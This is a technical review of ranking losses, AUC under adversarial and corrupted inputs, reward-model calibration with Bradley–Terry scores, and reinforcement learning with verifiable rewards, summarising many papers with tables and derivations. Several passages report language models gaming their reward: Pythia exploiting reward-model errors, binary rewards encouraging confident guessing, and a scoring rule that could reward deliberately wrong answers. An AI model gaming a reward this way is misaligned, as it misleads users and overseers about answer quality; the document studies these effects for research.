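| Ranker | No relevant result in top ten | Trained on MS MARCO | Trained on government pages | Typo test: original query | One typo | Two typos |
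|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 55.6% | 0.278 | 0.273 | 0.261 | 0.200 | 0.145 |
| LambdaMART | 50.1% | 0.271 | 0.219 | 0.271 | 0.235 | 0.210 |
| BERT | 42.5% | 0.280 | 0.109 | 0.280 | 0.203 | 0.138 |
| ColBERT | 37.9% | 0.336 | 0.112 | 0.336 | 0.261 | 0.164 |

On familiar data, the pretrained networks had higher averages than the older rankers and failed completely on fewer MS MARCO queries. Their results also varied least between queries on all three datasets. Models with higher averages had lower variance (a correlation of −0.99), partly because Wu and colleagues divided the variance by the square of the average.

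On Robust04, a set of 250 queries about news articles, BERT had a higher NDCG over the first 20 results than BM25 (0.433 against 0.420). But it left more queries without a relevant result in the top ten (9.2% against 8.0%), a difference of only about three queries.

The pretrained networks did much worse on unfamiliar data. When the training data came from government web pages instead of MS MARCO, ColBERT's score fell by 67% and BERT's by 61%, while LambdaMART's fell by 19% and BM25's by 2%. Unfamiliar types of question caused smaller losses. ColBERT scored 0.325 on questions about numbers after training on such questions, but 0.227 after training only on questions about locations, below BM25's 0.253. Training on all four other types raised its score to 0.285, but also gave it four times as much data.

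Typos lowered the scores of most of the rankers. ColBERT was still the best after one typo, but LambdaMART was ahead after two. DSSM, an early neural network, lost the least, less than 1%, but it had scored only 0.122 on the original queries. DSSM breaks words into short groups of letters, so a typo leaves many of the groups intact, whereas BERT may break a misspelled word into several unfamiliar pieces.

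The last test used web pages that students had rewritten over several rounds to move them up the rankings and earn bonus marks. The top result changed least often under BM25 and most often under LambdaMART. This is weak evidence of fragility, because an accurate ranker would also change its top result when a rewrite made another page the best match.

These results don't isolate the effect of ranking losses, since the rankers also differ in structure, pretraining and input features. The drops in performance don't simply follow the type of loss either. LambdaMART, which trains on whole lists, dropped less than BERT on unfamiliar data and typos, even though BERT turned its output into a score with a sigmoid, as pointwise models do.

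### Changing only the loss in text rankers

Morand, Vast and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders*. They trained each of nine pretrained language models on MS MARCO with six losses, three times per loss. They drew training examples the same way for log loss and the pairwise hinge loss, and each example had a query, a relevant passage and an irrelevant one. The table shows NDCG@10 averaged over the nine models. BEIR and LoTTE are collections of datasets from other domains.

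| Test data | Log loss | Pairwise hinge loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.398 | 0.429 | 0.031 |
| BEIR | 0.420 | 0.469 | 0.049 |
| LoTTE | 0.463 | 0.509 | 0.046 |
| Robust04 | 0.343 | 0.428 | 0.085 |

The hinge loss, which does not preserve probabilities, beat log loss, which does, for every model on every row, and its lead was larger on unfamiliar data than on MS MARCO. Morand and colleagues had chosen the learning rates using log loss, which should have favoured it. They also picked the best version of each model using small samples from BEIR, but not from LoTTE or Robust04, so BEIR was not entirely unfamiliar.

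Ranking losses can also be sensitive to the choice of irrelevant passages used in training. Softmax loss was among the best methods compared when these passages came from the top 500 search results, but the worst when they came from the top 50. Morand and colleagues think this is because many passages in the top 50 are relevant but not labelled as such, so training teaches the model to rank good answers lower. All these results are averages over queries, so they don't show what happened to the hardest ones.

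In *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking*, Seetharaman, Zamani and colleagues (2026) trained one family of rankers with log loss, RankNet and a listwise loss. At a billion parameters, RankNet had the highest NDCG@10 on MS MARCO, at 0.378, about 2 points ahead of the listwise loss and 4 to 5 points ahead of log loss. But the RankNet models' softmax loss, measured on one relevant passage and a sample of irrelevant ones, became erratic at larger sizes. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this measure, so the problem must lie in the differences between scores. RankNet made calibration worse here without lowering the average quality of the ranking.

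*FlashEvaluator* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for why ranking losses might transfer better. Suppose all candidates for a request get feedback that is 0.1 higher in training than in later use. A pointwise model learns the higher level, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to its squared error. In a softmax loss, the shift cancels. However, raising every prediction by 0.1 doesn't change the order, so the extra error can't directly explain a lower NDCG. The shift could still affect ranking if a small model uses capacity to learn it.

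The same invariance is a weakness when one cut-off has to work for all queries. Softmax loss leaves a constant undetermined for each query, and *Optimizing What Matters* (2025) proves that these constants can bring the AUC over all queries close to 0.5. If the constants are far enough apart, they alone determine whether a relevant document for one query outscores an irrelevant document for another.

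A test outside search also favoured a pairwise loss. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) trained the same model twice on identical data, once with each kind of loss. The model judges single steps in a chain of reasoning, and the pairwise version accepted fewer wrong steps. That alone does not prove that it judges steps better, because lower scores for all steps would have the same effect at a fixed cut-off.

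### Why AUC suits rare classes, and how little it takes to ruin it

Many developers choose AUC because it gives a rare class the same total weight as the common one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A model that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate, and the ill patients supply only 1% of the terms in an ordinary log loss. Ranking one ill patient below all the healthy ones lowers AUC by 1/10, while ranking one healthy patient above all the ill ones lowers it by only 1/990.

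Some developers also hope that models trained with AUC losses will perform better on unfamiliar data. *DACTYL* (2025) gives this as one reason for training text classifiers on partial AUC, which covers only part of the ROC curve.

However, the large weight on each rare case means that a change to a few cases can destroy the AUC. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DRAUC*, prove this for a simple model in which all positives have the score x₊ and all negatives have the lower score x₋. An attacker may move any case, and the cost is the average squared distance moved. If p is the share of positives, bringing both classes to a common point m costs

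p(x₊ − m)² + (1 − p)(m − x₋)²

This is lowest at m = p·x₊ + (1 − p)·x₋, where it equals

p(1 − p)(x₊ − x₋)²

At that point the two classes are tied, and a tiny further push puts every pair in the wrong order, so AUC goes from 1 to 0.

With one positive at 0.99 and 99 negatives at 0.01, the common point is 0.0198. The positive moves almost the whole distance and the negatives hardly move. The mean squared distance moved is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.98² = 0.0095. (Dai and colleagues give 0.0097, apparently because they did not square 0.98.) With equal numbers of positives and negatives, it would be 0.24, about 25 times as high. Moving only the rare positive gives 0.0096, almost as low as the best attack.

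The proof is about the metric and doesn't show that training on AUC makes a network fragile. If a rare class has one case in 100 and an attack moves that case to the wrong side, accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%, even though the model now gets the whole class wrong. AUC falls much further, as it should. A rare class also takes less change to attack only when the change is averaged over all cases. If the attacker may change each image only by a fixed amount, a rare image is no easier to attack than a common one.

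In robust training, developers train the network on worst-case altered versions of its own data. This is difficult when small alterations are enough to misrank rare positives. If every class has the same limit on alteration, rare positives can end up among the negatives while keeping their positive labels, so the network in effect learns from wrong labels. Dai and colleagues therefore give each class its own limit.

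### AUC training on altered images

In *AdAUC*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared log loss with an AUC loss, using the same type of network and three image datasets with about one positive for every nine negatives. They then attacked the networks by changing each pixel slightly in the direction that did the most harm. In the table, "20 steps" means the attack repeated this change 20 times within the same limit on each pixel. The last two columns are for networks that also had robust training. All figures are AUCs, so a value below 0.5 means the network ranked most positive-negative pairs in the wrong order.

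| Dataset and loss | Clean | One step | 20 steps | Robust training: clean | Robust training: 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, log loss | 0.726 | 0.404 | 0.004 | 0.683 | 0.432 |
| CIFAR-10, AUC loss | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.006 | 0.753 | 0.528 |
| CIFAR-100, log loss | 0.638 | 0.121 | 0.011 | 0.620 | 0.268 |
| CIFAR-100, AUC loss | 0.646 | 0.516 | 0.121 | 0.631 | 0.407 |
| MNIST, log loss | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.000 | 0.955 | 0.882 |
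| MNIST, AUC loss | 0.990 | 0.931 | 0.391 | 0.985 | 0.932 |

The networks trained on log loss were extremely fragile, so networks can be fragile without a ranking loss. The AUC loss did better in every column. Hou and colleagues think it leaves more room around the rare positives. Without robust training, its lead after 20 attack steps remained clear on CIFAR-100 and MNIST but almost vanished on CIFAR-10. The AUC-trained network's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.189 after 10 steps to 0.006 after 20, so the AUC loss may mainly have slowed the attack on that dataset.

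Robust training helped far more than the choice of loss on CIFAR-10, and it moderately lowered AUC on clean images, by 0.036 with the AUC loss and 0.043 with log loss. Hou and colleagues also show why the attack used in training should target AUC itself. In their small example, an attack lowered accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 but raised AUC from 0.714 to 0.762.

Dai and colleagues instead used standard sets of corrupted images, which no attacker had designed against a particular network. They trained the same two networks with log loss, an ordinary AUC loss and their robust AUC loss, each time keeping the version with the best AUC on validation data. The table shows the larger network's AUCs, first on clean images and then on corrupted ones.

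| Data | Log loss | AUC loss | Robust AUC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% positives | 0.661 / 0.644 | 0.689 / 0.640 | 0.685 / 0.655 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% positives | 0.956 / 0.869 | 0.952 / 0.857 | 0.943 / 0.902 |
| Tiny ImageNet, vehicles | 0.978 / 0.863 | 0.976 / 0.811 | 0.977 / 0.885 |

Here the ordinary AUC loss was less robust than log loss. Over all 14 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, it gave an average AUC 0.003 higher than log loss did on clean images but 0.014 lower on corrupted ones. Much of the difference comes from three Tiny ImageNet results, in which its AUC was about 0.05 lower. These are the clearest signs in any of the controlled studies that training on a ranking metric can reduce robustness, and they contradict Hou and colleagues' results. The type of alteration may explain the disagreement, but the networks and data also differ.

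The robust AUC loss largely solved the problem. On CIFAR-10 with 20% positives, its AUC was 0.009 lower than the ordinary AUC loss's on clean images but 0.045 higher on corrupted ones. Separate budgets for the two classes beat a shared budget in 9 of the 14 comparisons on corrupted images, but the average gain was less than 0.001. The ease of attacking the rare class therefore seems to matter less in practice than the proof suggests.

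### Giving the worst cases more weight

Developers who care about the worst cases can build them into the objective. One established method, Group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst-performing group in the training data. This works less well if the model will later serve new groups, since the worst group in training may not resemble the worst one in use. Liu and colleagues instead spread the extra weight over several weak groups, using the discount from NDCG. After each pass through the data, they sort the groups by accuracy, starting with the worst at r = 0, and give each group up to a cut-off C the weight

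log₂(C + 2) / log₂(r + 2)

With C = 6, the worst group has a weight of 3, the second worst 1.89 and the third worst 1.5, and the seventh and all later groups have a weight of 1. Liu and colleagues report that this method outperformed several others, including Group DRO, on real and synthetic data. It requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

The same idea applies within a single ranked list. A patent examiner may need every relevant document, so the position of the last one determines how good the list is. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra, 2023) proposes comparing lists from the bottom up. The list that places its last relevant item higher is better, and if the lists tie, the comparison moves to the next-to-last relevant item.

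Suppose list A has its three relevant documents in places 1, 2 and 50, and list B has them in places 5, 10 and 20. NDCG scores A at 0.85 and B at 0.42. The bottom-up comparison ranks B higher, because an examiner looking for all three can stop after 20 documents instead of 50. In tests on search and recommendation data, Diaz and colleagues found that this bottom-up method distinguished between systems better than existing recall measures and was more stable when some relevance labels were missing.

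## Reward models: scores learned from pairwise preferences

A reward model is a network that scores an answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. The definition in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) requires only that better answers to the same prompt get higher scores. It doesn't require scores to be comparable across prompts, and the usual training doesn't make them so.

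### From choices to scores

The training data are usually pairs. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns the gap between two scores into the probability of each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88. If the chosen answer has the score r₊ and the rejected one r₋, the log loss on the choice is

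Bradley–Terry loss = log(1 + exp(r₋ − r₊))

This is the pairwise logistic loss again, applied to two answers to one prompt.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what the Bradley–Terry formula assumes about annotators. Each answer has a fixed true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to each score, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution.

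The model suits contests with many rounds. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, used it on 1.7 million comparisons of 130 systems, an average of more than 26,000 per system. But in reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so a network has to learn from features that many answers share. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true scores are smooth enough, such a network's preference probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, though its scores approach the true scores only up to an additive constant.

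### A separate constant for every prompt

Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the preference probabilities and the loss do not change either. The same is true of ranking losses in search. Because the number can differ from prompt to prompt, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the zero level arbitrary for each prompt. A score of 3 may belong to the better of two excellent poems or to the better of two dangerous answers to a medical question. The medical pair would fit the training data equally well with scores of 3 and 1 or of −7 and −9.

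Sharing one network across prompts limits this variation, as it does in search. But Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, found that median scores still differed widely across 100 prompts. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in answer quality, because a language model answers some prompts better than others.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested whether a reward model's score for a single answer can serve as a probability. They used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on 26 million preference pairs, to judge whether answers in five domains, including maths and code, were correct. When converted to probabilities with the sigmoid function, the raw scores predicted that 90% of the answers were correct, but only 47% were. Platt scaling on 100 labelled answers cut the ECE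 from 0.455 to 0.073. However, the AUC was only 0.708, compared with 0.809 for a judge built by the researchers' own company. This AUC compares answers to different prompts, so it would be lower if each prompt's scores were shifted by an arbitrary constant. A poor ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones would also lower it.

### Cut-offs, comparisons and combined rewards

A company might want its chatbot to pass a question to a human whenever no answer scores above 2. Because training on pairwise preferences lets all the scores for a prompt shift by an arbitrary constant, that rule can reject good answers to one question and accept bad answers to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a calibration layer before using such scores for safety checks or routing requests. As with search queries, a single calibration curve for all prompts can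 only partly solve the problem.

Kalayci and colleagues replace the fixed cut-off with a high percentile of the scores that the language model's answers to the same prompt would get. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt raises the answer's score and the percentile equally, so it doesn't change which answers pass. Their method matched the reward of best-of-N sampling with 15–35% fewer answers on average. But a percentile compares an answer only with others from the same language model, so the best of many bad answers still passes.

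Comparing average scores between prompts has a similar flaw. A developer looking for the prompts a language model handles worst may find only those with the lowest constants.

When developers combine several reward models, adding a constant to one model's scores can change which answer wins under some combining rules but not others. Suppose one model scores answers A and B at 3 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 1. Adding the scores gives 3 and 2, so A wins. Taking the lower score for each answer, a cautious rule, gives 0 and 1, so B wins. Now add 5 to both of the second model's scores, which changes none of its preferences. The sums become 8 and 7, and A still wins. The lower scores become 3 and 1, so A wins under the cautious rule too.

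*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods from ETH Zurich, describes a related problem with ensembles, which measure uncertainty by the spread of several models' scores. Two models that predict the same preferences can make the ensemble look very uncertain if the constants added to their scores differ. One remedy is to penalise (r₊ + r₋)², which centres each pair's scores on zero. This makes the models' scores comparable, but it also gives a pair of bad answers the same average as a pair of good ones.

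### Why the constant cancels in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards high scores and penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) the probability before this training. For each prompt, training maximises

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − λ Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) to the rewards changes only the first sum:

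Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) + c(x)] = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) + c(x)

The probabilities add up to 1, so the extra term is c(x) whatever the model does, and the best choice of π stays the same. The solution shows this as well:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ)

Adding a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt x multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/λ), so the probabilities stay the same. For example, if two answers start out equally likely and λ is 1, scores of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 103 and 101.

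Training relies on sampled answers, so adding a large constant to the scores would make the model's updates noisier without changing their expected direction. Many algorithms avoid this noise by subtracting the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

Direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model, uses the same cancellation. Solving the last formula for the reward gives

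r(x, y) = λ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry loss, and developers can train the language model directly on the pairs.

The scale of the scores affects the probabilities. Doubling scores of 3 and 1 to 6 and 2 changes the probabilities from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.98 and 0.02.

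### Calibrated preferences on RewardBench 2

The predicted preference between two answers is a probability and can be calibrated, although a single score is not a probability. The Bradley–Terry loss encourages calibration because it is a log loss.

*RewardUQ* trained reward models on about 62,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs. For the two model sizes it examined most closely, the preference probabilities had an ECE below 0.1. This is weak evidence that the probabilities are useful, because the test counts each pair in both orders, so a model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of 0. The smaller model's predictions did cluster around 50%. The paper had also screened the settings for low calibration error on validation data.

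RewardBench 2, its successor, is harder. Each prompt has four answers, one of them correct, except in one category that allows ties. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry models on its leaderboard. They converted the four scores for each prompt into probabilities of being the best answer, pooled these over all prompts and computed ECE with ten bins. Better-calibrated models tended to rank higher on the leaderboard. Calibration was most closely related to accuracy in the categories for safety and staying on topic, and least in maths and precise instruction-following. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in maths and instruction-following because a small slip can ruin a whole answer.

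However, the published formula is incorrect because it divides each raw score by the sum of the four. The Bradley–Terry model, extended to four answers, uses the softmax, which takes the exponential of each score before dividing. For scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the published formula gives the first answer 50%, while the softmax gives it 71%. Adding 10 to all four scores lowers the published formula's result to 28% but leaves the softmax result at 71%. If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, their calibration errors depend partly on arbitrary constants in the scores.

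Agnihotri and Kapoor report figures for the Skywork model on this benchmark and three others. They fitted a calibration map on 100 labelled items, tested it on a separate half of the questions, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The last column gives results for their company's 27-billion-parameter judge. The Brier scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Judge's Brier score |
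|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the best answer | 0.894 | 0.030 | 0.153 | 0.214 |
| RM-Bench | Pick the preferred answer | 0.951 | 0.022 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
| JudgeBench | Pick the correct answer | 0.744 | 0.063 | 0.352 | 0.297 |
| PPE | Judge a single answer | 0.668 | 0.073 | 0.217 | 0.184 |

The reward model beat the judge on the two benchmarks most like its training data and lost on the two that test correctness. Calibration on such benchmarks is also measured against one official label per item, so it doesn't show that 70% of people prefer an answer when the model predicts 70%.

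### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need the Bradley–Terry formula, because it only has to identify the better answer, and any increasing transformation of the true score does that equally well. They propose training reward models to order answers correctly, and show that an ordinary yes-or-no classifier can also do this. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, they found such classifiers to be an effective alternative to Bradley–Terry.

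The argument is sound for best-of-N sampling, where only the top answer matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect pairwise accuracy (one that orders every pair correctly) is always optimal for this kind of sampling. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because it affects the final probabilities, as the doubled scores showed, and the speed of training.

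### Pairwise accuracy and the spread of rewards

Razin and colleagues measure the spread as the variance of the rewards over the answers the language model is likely to give. This variance equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two randomly drawn answers. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of reward models, depends only on the sign of each gap, not its size.

A simplified language model with one adjustable number for each possible answer shows why the spread matters. Ignoring the penalty, training changes the number for answer y at the rate

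π(y|x) × [r(x, y) − average reward]

If two answers are equally likely and have rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the rates are 0.05 and −0.05. With rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, the order is the same but the rates are ten times smaller. An answer that the model almost never gives contributes almost nothing, no matter how high its reward is.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward's variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The hard part of the proof is showing that a tiny gradient doesn't soon grow, which they do by proving that the higher derivatives are also tiny when the variance is low.

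They also prove that, for the simplified model, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that gets almost every pair wrong. Training is fast in the second case if the reward model gives one good answer a far higher reward than all the others. Since the variance depends on which answers the language model is likely to give, the best reward model for one language model can be a poor choice for another.

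Razin and colleagues put every reward model on the same scale before comparing them, because multiplying all the rewards by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold. Rescaling can't fix a reward model that gives likely answers similar rewards and unlikely answers widely different ones, because it multiplies every gap between rewards by the same factor.

They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. A strong existing reward model stood in for human judgement and defined the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of pairs written by Pythia, and made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, the squeezed version, and the true reward.

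| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Half from Pythia | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| None from Pythia | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on the squeezed rewards raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to have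 low variance.

A reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. With imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall, as Pythia learned to exploit the reward models' errors. With accurate ones, Pythia also tended to reach a given true reward while moving less far from the starting model.

A test of four public reward models on several language models showed that high variance isn't enough either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the largest rise in the true reward. Which of the four worked best depended on the language model.

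Unlike accuracy, the Bradley–Terry loss determines the gaps between scores. If annotators split 51 to 49 between two answers, the calibrated gap is only 0.04. Accurate probabilities can therefore slow training when people have no strong preference between the likely answers.

### Giving the scores a fixed zero

To recognise when every answer is bad, a reward model needs information that pairwise choices don't contain. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject all the answers. Rejection has a fixed score of 0, like the virtual candidate that Yan and colleagues added to search lists, so the probability of choosing answer i is

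exp(rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(rⱼ))

When annotators can reject both answers, a score above 0 means that they would choose the answer over rejection more often than not if those were the only two options. Suppose two answers have scores of 1 and −0.5. Then 63% of annotators choose the first, 14% the second and 23% neither. With scores of −2 and −3.5, 86% choose neither. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model treats the two pairs identically because it uses only the gap between scores, which is 1.5 in both cases.

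In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that best-of-N sampling let through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. Their system generates answers in small batches and stops when one scores above the cut-off. It let through 70% fewer unacceptable answers when set up to be strict, and was 22% faster on average in a film-review test when set up for speed. A score of 0 marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers only if the training data keep rejections at their natural frequency. Discarding half of the rejections to balance the data would raise every score by log 2, or 0.69, and push some unacceptable answers above 0.

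Some methods also train on absolute ratings. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) fits scores for paintings to experts' pairwise choices, with a penalty on the squared distance between each score and the experts' rating on a five-point scale. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one network with two outputs, one that learns from pairs and one that predicts ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. This made the reward model harder to exploit on unfamiliar prompts. But the ratings fix the level of only the second output, and the first can still be shifted by any constant for each prompt.

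*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) ties scores to quality levels, such as bad, normal and good. With this step, a 32-billion-parameter reward model's expected calibration error on RewardBench fell from 10.6% to 5.2%, and its accuracy rose from 81% to 91%. Sun and colleagues suggest having annotators also compare answers to different prompts, which requires no ratings. If enough comparisons link the prompts, only one unknown constant remains, shared by all the prompts, but this still doesn't establish which scores are good enough.

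Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, calibrated on 1,024 labelled answers, outputs the probability that an answer is correct. Using that probability as the reward raised a small language model's score on a maths test from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with a judge that had the same underlying model but nearly twice the calibration error raised the score to 75.5%, and the gap between the two results could be due to chance. Better calibration may have had little effect because the training algorithm subtracts the average reward for each prompt, so the overall level of the probabilities doesn't affect training.

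The calibration also didn't fully carry over to harder problems. When the researchers trained only on problems that the language model mostly failed, the judge gave the model's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were.

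## Language models rewarded only for correct answers

When a program can check answers, as it can in much of mathematics and coding, developers can give a language model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so they don't need a reward model trained on people's preferences. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the standard way to train models to reason at length before they answer.

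The binary reward is a threshold metric like accuracy, because it depends only on whether the answer is right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so the reward favors guessing over admitting ignorance. It also does not constrain the model's stated confidence, because a lucky guess earns 1 whether that confidence is high or low.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual tests of language models also reward guessing. In their earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they reviewed ten influential evaluations and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

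### Stated confidence after training

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs with the necessary facts, so the model often had to guess. One version of the model received the binary reward. Another also had to state a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward was

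Reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 15,000 maths problems. In the table, AUC is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

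| Training and test | Measure | Before training | Binary reward | Brier penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, six unfamiliar tasks | Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| | AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Maths, three maths tests | Accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
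| | ECE | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths, five unfamiliar tasks | Accuracy | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| | ECE | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The penalty greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The 0.9-point difference on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error of about 3 points for each figure.

The binary reward also lowered ECE on the tasks used for training, from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA and from 0.39 to 0.26 in maths. It raised ECE only on unfamiliar tasks. The model's average confidence was already about 93% before HotpotQA training, judging by its accuracy and ECE. After training with the binary reward, it gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%, so its ECE on each test equalled its error rate. ECE fell on HotpotQA because the model got more answers right. On unfamiliar tasks, its accuracy hardly changed, and the extra confidence raised ECE.

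Even this harm may come partly from how the researchers asked for the confidence. When they told the same binary-reward model to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on unfamiliar tasks was 0.39, slightly lower than before training. The binary reward also did almost no harm to two other models, leaving ECE on unfamiliar tasks at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and changing it from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. Adding the penalty lowered these to 0.20 and 0.17. These results suggest that the binary reward mostly fails to correct existing overconfidence.

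The penalty did not improve calibration on every test. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test that was easy for all the models, the binary-reward model was right 91% of the time and always nearly certain, so its ECE was only 0.09. The model trained with the penalty was just as accurate but underconfident, with an ECE of 0.30. Its confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.50.

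Post-hoc calibration worked fairly well as an alternative to the penalty. Damani and colleagues kept the binary-reward model and trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether its answers were right. This gave an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on unfamiliar tasks, but a developer would have to run two large models. After maths training, the gap between the two methods on unfamiliar tasks was wider, with an ECE of 0.33 for the second model and 0.25 for the penalty.

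### Why the Brier penalty does not favour wrong answers

A penalty for miscalibrated confidence could lead a model to give answers that are certain to be wrong and state a confidence of 0, which would make it perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward doesn't favour this.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct. Subtracting the expected Brier score of a stated confidence q gives an expected reward of

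p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)²

For any given answer, this is highest when q = p, so the model should state its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10% and −0.80 if it states 100%. Guessing is still slightly better than saying "I don't know", but only if the model states low confidence in the guess.

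Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it can't replace the Brier score here. With an honest confidence, the expected reward would be

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus the log score of the model's stated confidence, a calibrated model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 0 at p = 0 and −0.31 at p = 0.3, and the expected reward is positive only above about p = 0.65. A model with a 30% chance of being right would therefore get a higher expected reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to λ doesn't fully solve the problem, because the slope of the expected reward becomes λ + log(p/(1 − p)), which is still negative when p is small enough. With the Brier score, the slope is λ − 1 + 2p, which is never negative if λ is at least 1.

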